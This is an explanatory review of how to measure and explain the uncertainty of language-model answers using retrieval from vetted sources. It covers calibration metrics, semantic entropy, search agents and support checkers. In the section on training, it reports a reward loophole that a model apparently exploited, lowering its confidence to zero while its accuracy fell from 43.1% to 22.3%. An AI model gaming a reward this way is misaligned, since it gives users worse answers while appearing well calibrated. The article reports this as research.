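# Using trustworthy sources to measure and explain the uncertainty of language model answers

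## What makes an answer uncertain, and what could a trusted source add?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers that developers set by training the model on a very large body of text. When the model answers a factual question, it relies on what training left in those parameters. A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so readers can't easily tell how far to rely on it.

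In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents relevant to the question from a library, and the model answers with their text in its input. The operator can restrict the library to vetted sources, meaning documents that a person has judged reliable or that meet a stated rule for reliability. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that medical systems draw their answers from a pre-approved set of texts, record where each answer came from, and refuse to answer when the evidence is absent. A vetted library might also let people measure how uncertain an answer is and see where the uncertainty comes from.

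### How a model answers from documents

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into short passages, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar matters) and stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the passages whose vectors match it best. It then typically adds those passages to the model's input next to the question, and the model writes an answer from both. Many systems attach citations so that a reader can open the passage behind a statement.

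The method and its name go back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their library was the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For a question $x$, the search program gave each passage $z$ a probability $p(z \mid x)$, and the system scored a possible answer $y$ by summing over the best-matching passages:

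$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The system computes how likely the answer is given each passage, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to passages that match the question better. The weight $p(z \mid x)$ measures how useful a passage is for the question. The formula has no term for the probability that the passage is true, and systems that paste passages into the input also lack one.

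Suppose someone asks when the bridge in a small town opened. The search returns an entry from the municipal archive that gives the year as 1931, and articles from two newspapers that give it as 1932. One of the newspapers may have copied the other. The model answers "1932" and cites both articles.

### Why the answer might be in doubt

The model may lack the fact because its training text never mentioned the bridge, in which case a search can supply it. The question may also be ambiguous. The town might have two bridges, or the bridge might have opened to walkers a year before it opened to cars. More documents will not help much there, so it makes sense to ask the user which bridge or opening they mean. Finally, the matter may be unsettled because the surviving records disagree and nobody can find better ones. In that case, the answer should include the doubt.

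Statisticians call doubt epistemic if more information would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain. This distinction is hard to apply to language. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) classifies ambiguous questions as aleatoric. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a clarifying question removes the ambiguity, and treats ambiguity as a separate category. It also separates questions with several acceptable answers, such as a request to name any one desert animal, where a model's answers may vary even though nothing is in doubt.

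### Reading confidence from a model

Researchers mostly read a model's confidence from one of three signals.

A language model already computes **token probabilities** when it writes an answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Both measures mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording, because the model splits probability between phrasings such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932". *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) also notes that token probabilities are unavailable for some closed models.

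**Agreement among repeated answers** gets round the wording problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. A second model then sorts the answers by meaning: two answers go into one group if each follows from the other, given the question. Semantic entropy is the spread of probability over the groups $c$:

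$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Without token probabilities, $P(c \mid x)$ can be estimated as the share of answers in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well. Suppose the model answers the bridge question from memory and gives 1932 seven times and 1931 three times. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different years would give 2.30. The measure detects answers that change between tries, but not an error that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

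**Stated confidence** is the estimate a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. This method requires no access to the model's internals and works for almost any task, but the estimate changes with how the request is phrased.

### Scoring the confidence

A confidence figure is useful if it matches how often the answers are right. The name for this match is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the system is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

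$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four of the first five are right, and two of the second five are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the model is overconfident in both. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

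Calibration doesn't measure whether the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The six right answers and four wrong ones here make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

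Changing only the confidence figures on the same ten answers shows how the two measures differ. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 for all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
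| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

A model that assigns 0.6 to every answer has a perfect ECE, because six answers in ten are right, but a reader can't use its figures to decide which answers to check. Lowering the original figures to 0.8 and 0.4 corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Real tests need far more than ten answers, because with groups of five, one more mistake changes a group's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

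The signals are informative but far from dependable. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy computed on the exact wording. Comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence are less reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the text placed before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average AUROC of the token score was 0.568 when that text was the bare question and 0.757 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so whether it did better or worse than the token score depended on the choice of preceding text, which many readers of such a comparison would not notice.

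How well a method detects bad answers also depends on the kind of doubt. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a necessary detail removed. They scored 16 methods on how well they pick out bad answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the questions with a single right answer, stated confidence scored 0.611 and semantic entropy 0.589. On the questions with several acceptable answers, the scores fell to 0.262 and 0.429. This is partly because a model may give each of $N$ equally good answers a probability of only $1/N$, which makes it look unsure even though any of them would be acceptable. When a necessary detail was missing, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so they looked confident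 even though the question was unclear. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and newer systems may behave differently.

It is hard to find out how well calibrated current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They add that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant tends to damage calibration even when it improves accuracy. Prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

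### The case for vetted sources

All three signals measure the model. A low figure doesn't show what is in doubt, and a high figure may rest on a mistake that was common in the training text. Nobody can look in the parameters and find the sentence that the date 1932 came from. Methods exist for tracing an output back to training examples, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider them less mature than the tools for measuring calibration. By contrast, Lewis and colleagues stressed from the start that the library a RAG system retrieves from consists of raw text, which people can read and edit.

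The most ambitious version of the proposal starts by splitting the answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. The next step is to find the relevant passage for each claim and test whether the claim follows from it. If it does, the passage supports the claim. The passage has an author, a date and a publisher, and someone can check a sample of the publisher's earlier statements to estimate its source reliability, the probability that what it states on a given kind of matter is true. Other texts on the same point can raise or lower the estimate if they are independent. The probability of the claim can then be calculated from the support and the reliability, without needing the model's own confidence in its answer.

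The explanation would come from the same materials. For the bridge, a reader would learn that the archive and the newspapers differ by a year, and that the two newspapers may not be independent sources. That is more useful than "70% confident", because the reader then knows what to look up next. If no passage bears on the question, the system has a visible reason to abstain from answering. If a passage is wrong, an editor can correct it without retraining the model.

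The way researchers set up their experiments gives some support to the optimistic view. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that came with some of their questions, because models that had the passages made too few mistakes to study. But someone had already selected those passages, while a working system has to find its own, and retrieved text can also inflate a model's confidence. Even a vetted library can contain errors. Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual.

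### Support, reliability and truth

The proposal therefore depends on separating three questions: whether the source supports the claim, whether the source is right, and whether the claim is true. If a source supports a claim and is right on that point, the claim is true. Support alone doesn't establish this, because the source may be wrong, and a true claim may have no support in the source. Many papers call a supported claim "grounded" or "faithful", which readers can easily take to mean "correct".

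A claim can be true even if no retrieved source supports it. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Some passages may have held useful clues, and for the rest the model could draw on its parameters. A strict check of support would mark many of these correct answers as failures.

A source can also support a claim and be wrong. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. The system named 68% of the 2018 office-holders correctly when it searched the 2018 Wikipedia, but only 4% when it searched the 2016 Wikipedia. An answer copied accurately from the older version is fully supported by the text but out of date. The articles may well have been right when they were written, so reliability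 depends on the date of the question as well as the quality of the source.

A language model can also draw a false claim from a reliable source that does not support it. In 2024 an AI-written search answer included the false claim that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. The system had retrieved a scholarly book in which the title of one chapter was a rhetorical question about this idea. Comparing the claim with the book's text might have caught the error, but rating the book's reliability would not have.

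In the bridge example, two articles support "1932" and the archive entry contradicts it. How much the articles should count depends on how often local newspapers get such dates right and whether the second reporter simply copied the first. If the bridge opened in 1931, the answer "1932" is false even though both articles are cited accurately.

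## Does looking things up make a model's confidence more accurate?

Suppose a model answers the bridge question from memory and gives 1931. A search then fetches the archive entry, which also gives 1931, and the model repeats its answer. Its confidence should go up. If the search had instead fetched one of the newspaper articles and the model had still answered 1931, it should have become less confident. Researchers can check this by asking a model the same question with and without a document and comparing its confidence.

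### Five rules for a trusted document

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) turned these expectations into five rules, which they call axioms, in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. Each rule compares the uncertainty of the answers a model gives with and without a document.

- If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, uncertainty should fall.
- If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, uncertainty should rise.
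- If the answer changes from one the document contradicts to one it supports, the new answer should carry less uncertainty than the old one.
- If the answer changes from one the document supports to one it contradicts, the new answer should carry more.
- If the answer stays the same and the document has nothing to do with the question, uncertainty should stay about the same.

The rules rest on the assumptions that the document is factually correct and doesn't contradict itself on the question. Given these, the two rules about changed answers follow from the principle that a wrong answer should carry more uncertainty than a right one. Soudani and colleagues offer the other three as intuitions. If the document is wrong, the rules can be wrong too, because the second one then requires more uncertainty for a correct answer. The rules also don't cover a model that switches from one answer the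 document contradicts to another.

Soudani and colleagues tested the usual measures against these rules, using 3,000 questions from each of three public sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). They asked two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, and drew ten answers per question. Each model answered with no document, with a random passage from the library, with a passage known to contain the answer, and with passages found by ordinary search programs. The researchers then scored the answers with seven measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy.

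One of the seven, the eigenvalue score, uses the similarity between every pair of the ten answers to count roughly how many different meanings they contain. It is 1 if all ten answers mean the same and 10 if no two are alike. On PopQA, Mistral's average score was 4.18 without a document and 1.08 with either the right passage or the random one. Llama 2 did a little better. Its score fell from 4.25 without a document to 2.28 with the random passage and 1.17 with the right one. On this question set, all seven measures fell for both models when the passage was irrelevant, even though irrelevant passages did not make the answers more accurate.

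On the questions where Mistral kept its answer despite the random passage, however, the eigenvalue score did not fall (it went from 1.22 to 1.45, a difference that was not statistically significant). The drop in the average must therefore come from questions where the passage changed the answer. The paper doesn't report the new answers. Mistral may have kept replying that the passage didn't contain the information, which would lower the score because ten identical refusals would count as perfect agreement.

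A good passage makes more answers right, so it should lower the measured uncertainty. But the measures also fell when they should have risen. They mostly satisfied the first and third rules and mostly violated the second and fourth. Their AUROC often dropped when a search program supplied the passages, but stayed about the same when the model received the right one.

The main test of the second and fourth rules is a little rough because it counts an answer as contradicted whenever it differs from the reference answer, even though a passage from a search program may not mention the matter. Some of the recorded failures could therefore be cases where the rule doesn't apply. A second version of the test used an automatic classifier to find contradictions between passage and answer, and it gave similar results for both rules.

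### A correction that checks for support

Soudani and colleagues then used the rules to repair the measures. Call the answer without a document $r_1$ and the answer with document $c$ $r_2$. The corrected uncertainty is the original figure $U$ times a factor:

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E(r_1, r_2) + k_2 R(c, r_1) + k_3 R(c, r_2)$$

$E$ measures how closely the two answers agree in meaning. $R$ measures how strongly the document supports an answer. It comes from a support checker, a model that scores how strongly a text supports or contradicts a claim. Both run from 0 to 1. MiniCheck was the checker that worked best. Trying values on 300 separate questions per set gave weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 for $k_1$ to $k_3$, and 1.20 for $k_4$.

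The table gives the factor for each rule, assuming that $E$ and $R$ are exactly 0 or 1. The last two columns show the share of cases that satisfied the rule for Llama 2 on PopQA, using the eigenvalue score and one of the search programs.

| Situation | Factor | Obeyed before correction | Obeyed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, document supports it | 0.20 | 55% | 83% |
| Same answer, document contradicts it | 1.15 | 7% | 25% |
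| New answer, document supports it | 0.30 | 93% | 97% |
| New answer, document supported the old one | 1.15 | 21% | 33% |
| Same answer, document irrelevant | 1.15 | not measured | not measured |

With MiniCheck, AUROC rose by 0.027 to 0.098 for all four corrected measures on all three question sets. For the eigenvalue score on PopQA, it rose from 0.624 to 0.722. That is a useful gain for a simple formula, although the second rule still failed in three out of four cases.

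Almost all the weight is on whether the document supports the final answer, so the gain comes mostly from adding a support check to an older uncertainty measure. The correction uses the same factor, 1.15, whether the document contradicts the answer or is just irrelevant, so it can't distinguish the two. It also assumes that the document is true. If the document is wrong and the model copies it, the formula still cuts the uncertainty to between a fifth and a third of its original value.

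Both models are old; Llama 2 came out in 2023. Soudani and colleagues chose them because the original papers on these measures had used them. Newer models may follow documents differently, and many now run the searches themselves.

### When the model runs the search

A search agent is a model that decides when to search, writes the query and may search again after reading the results. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests found such agents to be worse calibrated than models without tools. One of these tests was OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), a set of difficult questions for browsing systems. Xuan and colleagues wanted to know whether tools in general have this effect or only search.

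They compared search with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes and returns the output. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, in three set-ups: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in using the tool. The model stated its confidence in each. To keep the comparison fair, they averaged its confidence only over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

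Average confidence in these wrong answers rose with search. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.879 without search to 0.901 with instructions and 0.948 after training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different pages, it rose from 0.859 to 0.967. With the code interpreter, average confidence fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.968 to 0.868 on a harder set from the 2024 AIME competition.

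Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, which shows the model that something went wrong. A search nearly always returns some text, which usually shares words with the question whether or not it answers it. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot changed both the tool and the subject, from general knowledge to mathematics. Instructions to use code also made the model worse at mathematics (on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.6% before training raised it to 77.0%), which may account for some of the lost confidence. Even after training, the code agent was not well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.151 on MATH-500 and 0.692 on the 2024 AIME problems.

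Wrong answers can also become more confident without calibration getting worse overall. On Natural Questions, search and training together raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. The paper doesn't give the model's average confidence without search on all questions, but if it was close to the 0.88 on the shared wrong answers, it exceeded accuracy by about 0.72. The trained search agent's ECE was 0.528. On this rough estimate, search made the model's confidence more accurate overall but made the remaining errors harder to spot. For HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of 0.67 without search, against a measured ECE of 0.699 with it, so the higher accuracy there didn't improve calibration.

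A reader who wants to know which answers to check has reason to care more about the confident errors. Poor web pages can't explain all of these errors, because the trained agent seems to have searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web.

### Commercial models with built-in search

A model with 3 billion parameters is much smaller than those most people use. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four commercial models with built-in web search. The current version of the paper reports experiments from August 2026. Each model answered 783 questions with search switched off and then with search available. These questions were about facts from before the models' training ended, such as who held an office in a given year. The models could search up to twice but were not instructed to, and they stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Another 288 questions were about things that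 had changed since training, so the models had to search to get them right.

Search raised every model's accuracy on the older questions. Kale also reports that it damaged every model's calibration and made them all "systematically overconfident". The table gives the figures and adds a column for the share of wrong answers with search, which isn't in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Share wrong with search | ECE without search | ECE with search | Brier score with search |
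|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.154 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.093 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.132 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

These numbers can't all be right if the models were only overconfident. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, so overconfidence alone could give it an ECE of at most 0.093, even if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its listed ECE is 0.17. The rest would have to come from answers on which it was underconfident, which ECE also counts. The other three models have the same problem, though for Claude Haiku 4.5 the excess is small enough to be rounding.

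The paper's Brier scores add to the problem. It lists 0.29 for GPT-5, but the model would have scored 0.093 by claiming certainty on every answer. Even if GPT-5 had been completely certain of every wrong answer, its confidence in each right answer would have to be only about 0.53 to produce a score as bad as 0.29. That would be severe underconfidence, the opposite of what Kale concludes.

The appendix doesn't resolve this. It describes how Kale chose the questions and asked the models for their confidence, and it reports that two wordings of the confidence request gave similar figures on 100 questions (correlations of 0.84 to 0.88). It doesn't give another definition of ECE or mention that the calculation used only some of the questions. Restricting the calculation to questions on which the models searched wouldn't help, since all four Brier scores would still be higher than the share of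 wrong answers.

Other counts in the paper are inconsistent too. GPT-5's accuracy implies about 73 wrong answers out of 783, but a separate table lists 131 wrong answers after a search. Search may well have inflated confidence in these models, as it did in the small model that Xuan and colleagues tested, but Kale's calibration figures aren't evidence of this until someone corrects or explains them. The accuracy figures also call for some caution, although the improvement is large for every model.

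Kale also had two annotators sort samples of wrong answers by the step that failed. On the older questions, about 50% to 60% of the failures began with a poor search query. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. In other cases the query was fine but the sources were not good enough, which accounted for about 40% to 53% of the errors on recent changes. For example, a model searched for the president of Mozambique in 1996, found a *New York Times* article from 1975, and named the president of that time. The least common failure, at 7% to 17%, was misusing good evidence, as when a model looked at a list of Olympic host cities and named Tokyo as the latest summer host instead of Paris. These shares are approximate at best, because GPT-5's three figures for the recent questions add up to 106.8%.

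Vetting the sources would not have prevented the Mozambique error, because the 1975 article may be correct. It also would not have prevented the false claim about Obama, and it would not fix a bad query.

Changing the search did make a large difference on the questions about recent changes. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 71.4% with the built-in tools. It rose to between 85.3% and 90.9% when Kale replaced them with a simple program that ran a Google search and passed the model a summary of the top two results. The two setups differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search engine quality.

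The number of searches also helped predict whether an answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 77.7% of the older questions correctly when it searched once but only 35.1% when it searched twice, presumably because it tried again when the first results were unhelpful. An operator can see how many searches the model made without asking for its confidence.

### Does the right document explain the disagreement?

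Most of the discouraging results come from settings where the search may not have found the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, controlled this by giving models ten or twenty text passages and varying how many contained the answer. A search program picked the irrelevant passages for their resemblance to the question, so they were more like the wrong passages a real system would retrieve than random ones would be. The models had roughly 7 billion parameters and came from the Llama family for English questions and the Qwen family for Chinese ones. Most of the questions needed only one fact from one passage.

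The main measure of confidence was agreement. The model answered each question 16 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for this measure and two others.

| Measure of confidence | No passages | 10 irrelevant | 1 right, 9 irrelevant | 5 right, 5 irrelevant | 1 right, 19 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
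| Agreement, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Agreement, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Stated with a single answer, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Eigenvalue score, English | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.260 |

For agreement in English, ten irrelevant passages made the score worse than no passages did. Replacing one of them with a passage that contained the answer lowered the score to 0.026, and adding ten more irrelevant passages barely changed it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are well calibrated when a supporting passage is present, even among irrelevant ones.

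The Brier score exaggerates this somewhat, because it improves whenever more answers are right. A system that gets 97% of its answers right and assigns 0.97 to all of them scores 0.029, even if it can't tell which answers are wrong. The low scores do show that confidence and accuracy were both high. The scores also leave out refusals. When given only irrelevant passages, the models refused many questions that they could answer correctly without passages.

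The other two rows show a less consistent pattern. Stated confidence was better with ten irrelevant passages than with none, and better with one right passage in twenty than with one in ten, which is hard to explain. The eigenvalue score did worse when the right passage was included. Some of this may come from how the analysis rescales the eigenvalue score to between 0 and 1, which a Brier score requires. Still, testing only that measure would have suggested that good documents harm calibration.

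Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested whether adding other passages to the right one makes a model's stated confidence less accurate. They began with ordinary retrieval, giving four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages for each question. Every model's ECE, averaged over four question sets, was above 0.4. They then took the right passage and added two others, written for the test by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages either supported a wrong answer, stayed on the topic without answering the question, or were unrelated to it.

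Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration the most. Liu and colleagues report average increases in ECE of 31.6% and 35.1%, apparently meaning percentage points, for two models on two question sets, compared with the right passage alone. The models' average confidence hardly changed. They tended to pick one of the conflicting answers and state it about as confidently as if there were no conflict. In the bridge example, such a model would answer 1932 with about the same confidence whether or not it was given the archive entry.

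Irrelevant passages also did harm, even though the right passage was still there. Average confidence went up, and AUROC fell by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other. This fits poorly with the English agreement scores, which barely changed when Zhou and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages. The experiments measure confidence differently, and one of the two question sets here, Bamboogle, requires the model to combine facts. Either difference could contribute to the mismatch, but nobody has tested both designs on the same models and questions.

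So the presence of the right document explains much of the disagreement. This fits the results of Soudani and colleagues, whose measures kept their AUROC when the models had the right passage. Xuan and colleagues also found evidence for it when they tested their trained 3-billion-parameter search agent on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, first with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then with live web search. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. The agent's ECE was 0.610 with Wikipedia. With live web search, its overconfidence could have been at most 0.24, because only about 24% of its answers were wrong.

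It doesn't explain why, when documents conflict, confidence stays high but accuracy falls even though the right passage is present. A model's confidence after a search is therefore most trustworthy when the search has found the answer and nothing that disputes it, but you can't tell from the confidence figure alone whether that was the case.

### Training a model to report its doubt

Developers can also train models to state better confidence after a search. Xuan and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The obvious reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

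$$R = y - \lambda (q - y)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this has a loophole. Any answer with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong, so the model can safely earn 0 by giving bad answers with zero confidence. Something like this seems to have happened in training. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a low ECE of 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

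$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so being wrong never pays. The formula still rewards honest figures. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the best confidence to state:

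$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}$$

If the two weights are equal, this is simply $p$. If $\beta_2$ is larger, the model does best by understating its confidence.

With this reward, the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA-verified fell from 0.610 to 0.192, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. The ECE fell from 0.441 to 0.150 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.287 to 0.106 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller on Natural Questions, where the smallest model's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303. The smallest model's AUROC on SimpleQA-verified also rose, from 0.702 to 0.763, so the training did more than lower every confidence score. Xuan and colleagues also tried a standard rescaling, which left the AUROC at 0.702 and lowered the ECE only to 0.583.

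Liu and colleagues' method, NOVA, instead trains the model on examples of good reasoning about passages. The reasoning follows three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without them. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should again answer from its own knowledge.

To make the examples, the model answers questions from HotpotQA using deliberately mixed passages. It first judges whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages agree on an answer, then gives its own answer and confidence. A filter discards examples with wrong judgments or reasoning that ignores the rules. From the remaining attempts at each question, it keeps the one whose confidence best fits the outcome, close to 100% for a right answer or close to 0% for a wrong one. The model then trains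 on the remaining examples, about 2,000 in total.

Averaged over four models and four question sets, ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning about passages left the average at 0.406, no better than before. Putting the rules into the prompt, without any training, lowered it to about 0.35. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model assess the passages before it states a figure, and prompting alone can achieve a good part of it. The improvement was larger with passages from a real search program, from 0.49 to 0.30. An average gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy is still poor. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much the method would improve a frontier model.

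NOVA's first rule also doesn't suit a vetted library well. Soudani and colleagues assume that the document is right, so a model that keeps an answer the document contradicts should lose confidence in it. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the model can't reliably tell which passage is right, so they train it to rely on its memory. In the bridge example, a model trained this way would set aside the archive entry and both newspaper articles and use whatever its training text contained about a bridge in a small town, which may be nothing.

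## How can the match between an answer and its sources be turned into a probability?

The methods so far take confidence from the model and then correct it or retrain the model. An operator with a vetted library can instead have a separate program score how well the documents support each claim in the answer, then use labelled examples to convert those scores into probabilities.

Comparing an answer with its sources is useful even when the right document is already in the model's input. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

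### From an answer to scored claims

Suppose a system answers the bridge question with "The bridge opened in 1932. It replaced a ferry and cost more than planned." This answer contains three claims, and a language model usually separates them. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to split the whole answer into the smallest self-contained statements that a reader could check. The claim "It replaced a ferry" has to be rewritten to name the bridge and its town, because nobody can check a sentence about "it". Splitting can change the meaning. If the answer says that the bridge opened in 1932 according to one newspaper, and the splitter drops the newspaper, the remaining claim is stronger than what the model wrote.

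A support checker then compares each claim with the retrieved passages. The passages may support the claim, contradict it or not address it, and many cases fall in between. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the passage states that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The claim is that this period is the best time to harvest, which the passage suggests but doesn't state. AlignScore, the checker they used, gave the claim a score of 0.61. More than 40% of the claims in their long answers scored between 0.1 and 0.9.

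### How accurate are the checkers?

LLM-AggreFact is a public test of support checkers. It has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%.

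MiniCheck (2024) is the checker that worked best in the correction described earlier. Its 7-billion-parameter version averages 77.4%, and *HalluGuard* (2025) lists its result on each dataset. General language models used as judges did about as well. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 75.9% for GPT-4o and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. By November 2026, the top published system on the leaderboard was nimble-v4-max, which answers closed questions with a probability and writes no text. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, combines the judgments of three models and scored about the same.

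| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | RAG answers (RAGTruth) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 59.2% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 87.1% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 60.0% |

Two years of work have raised the average by about two percentage points, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore's result is two points wide. GauntletScore's more elaborate design showed no clear advantage over a single strong model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore reached 80.0%, and the general-purpose frontier model among its three readers reached 79.6% when Hobbs and Hinson asked it one question per claim.

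Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels. In a different dataset, from Fadeeva and colleagues, two people independently judged support for 100 claims and agreed on 78, which suggests that people often disagree about what counts as support.

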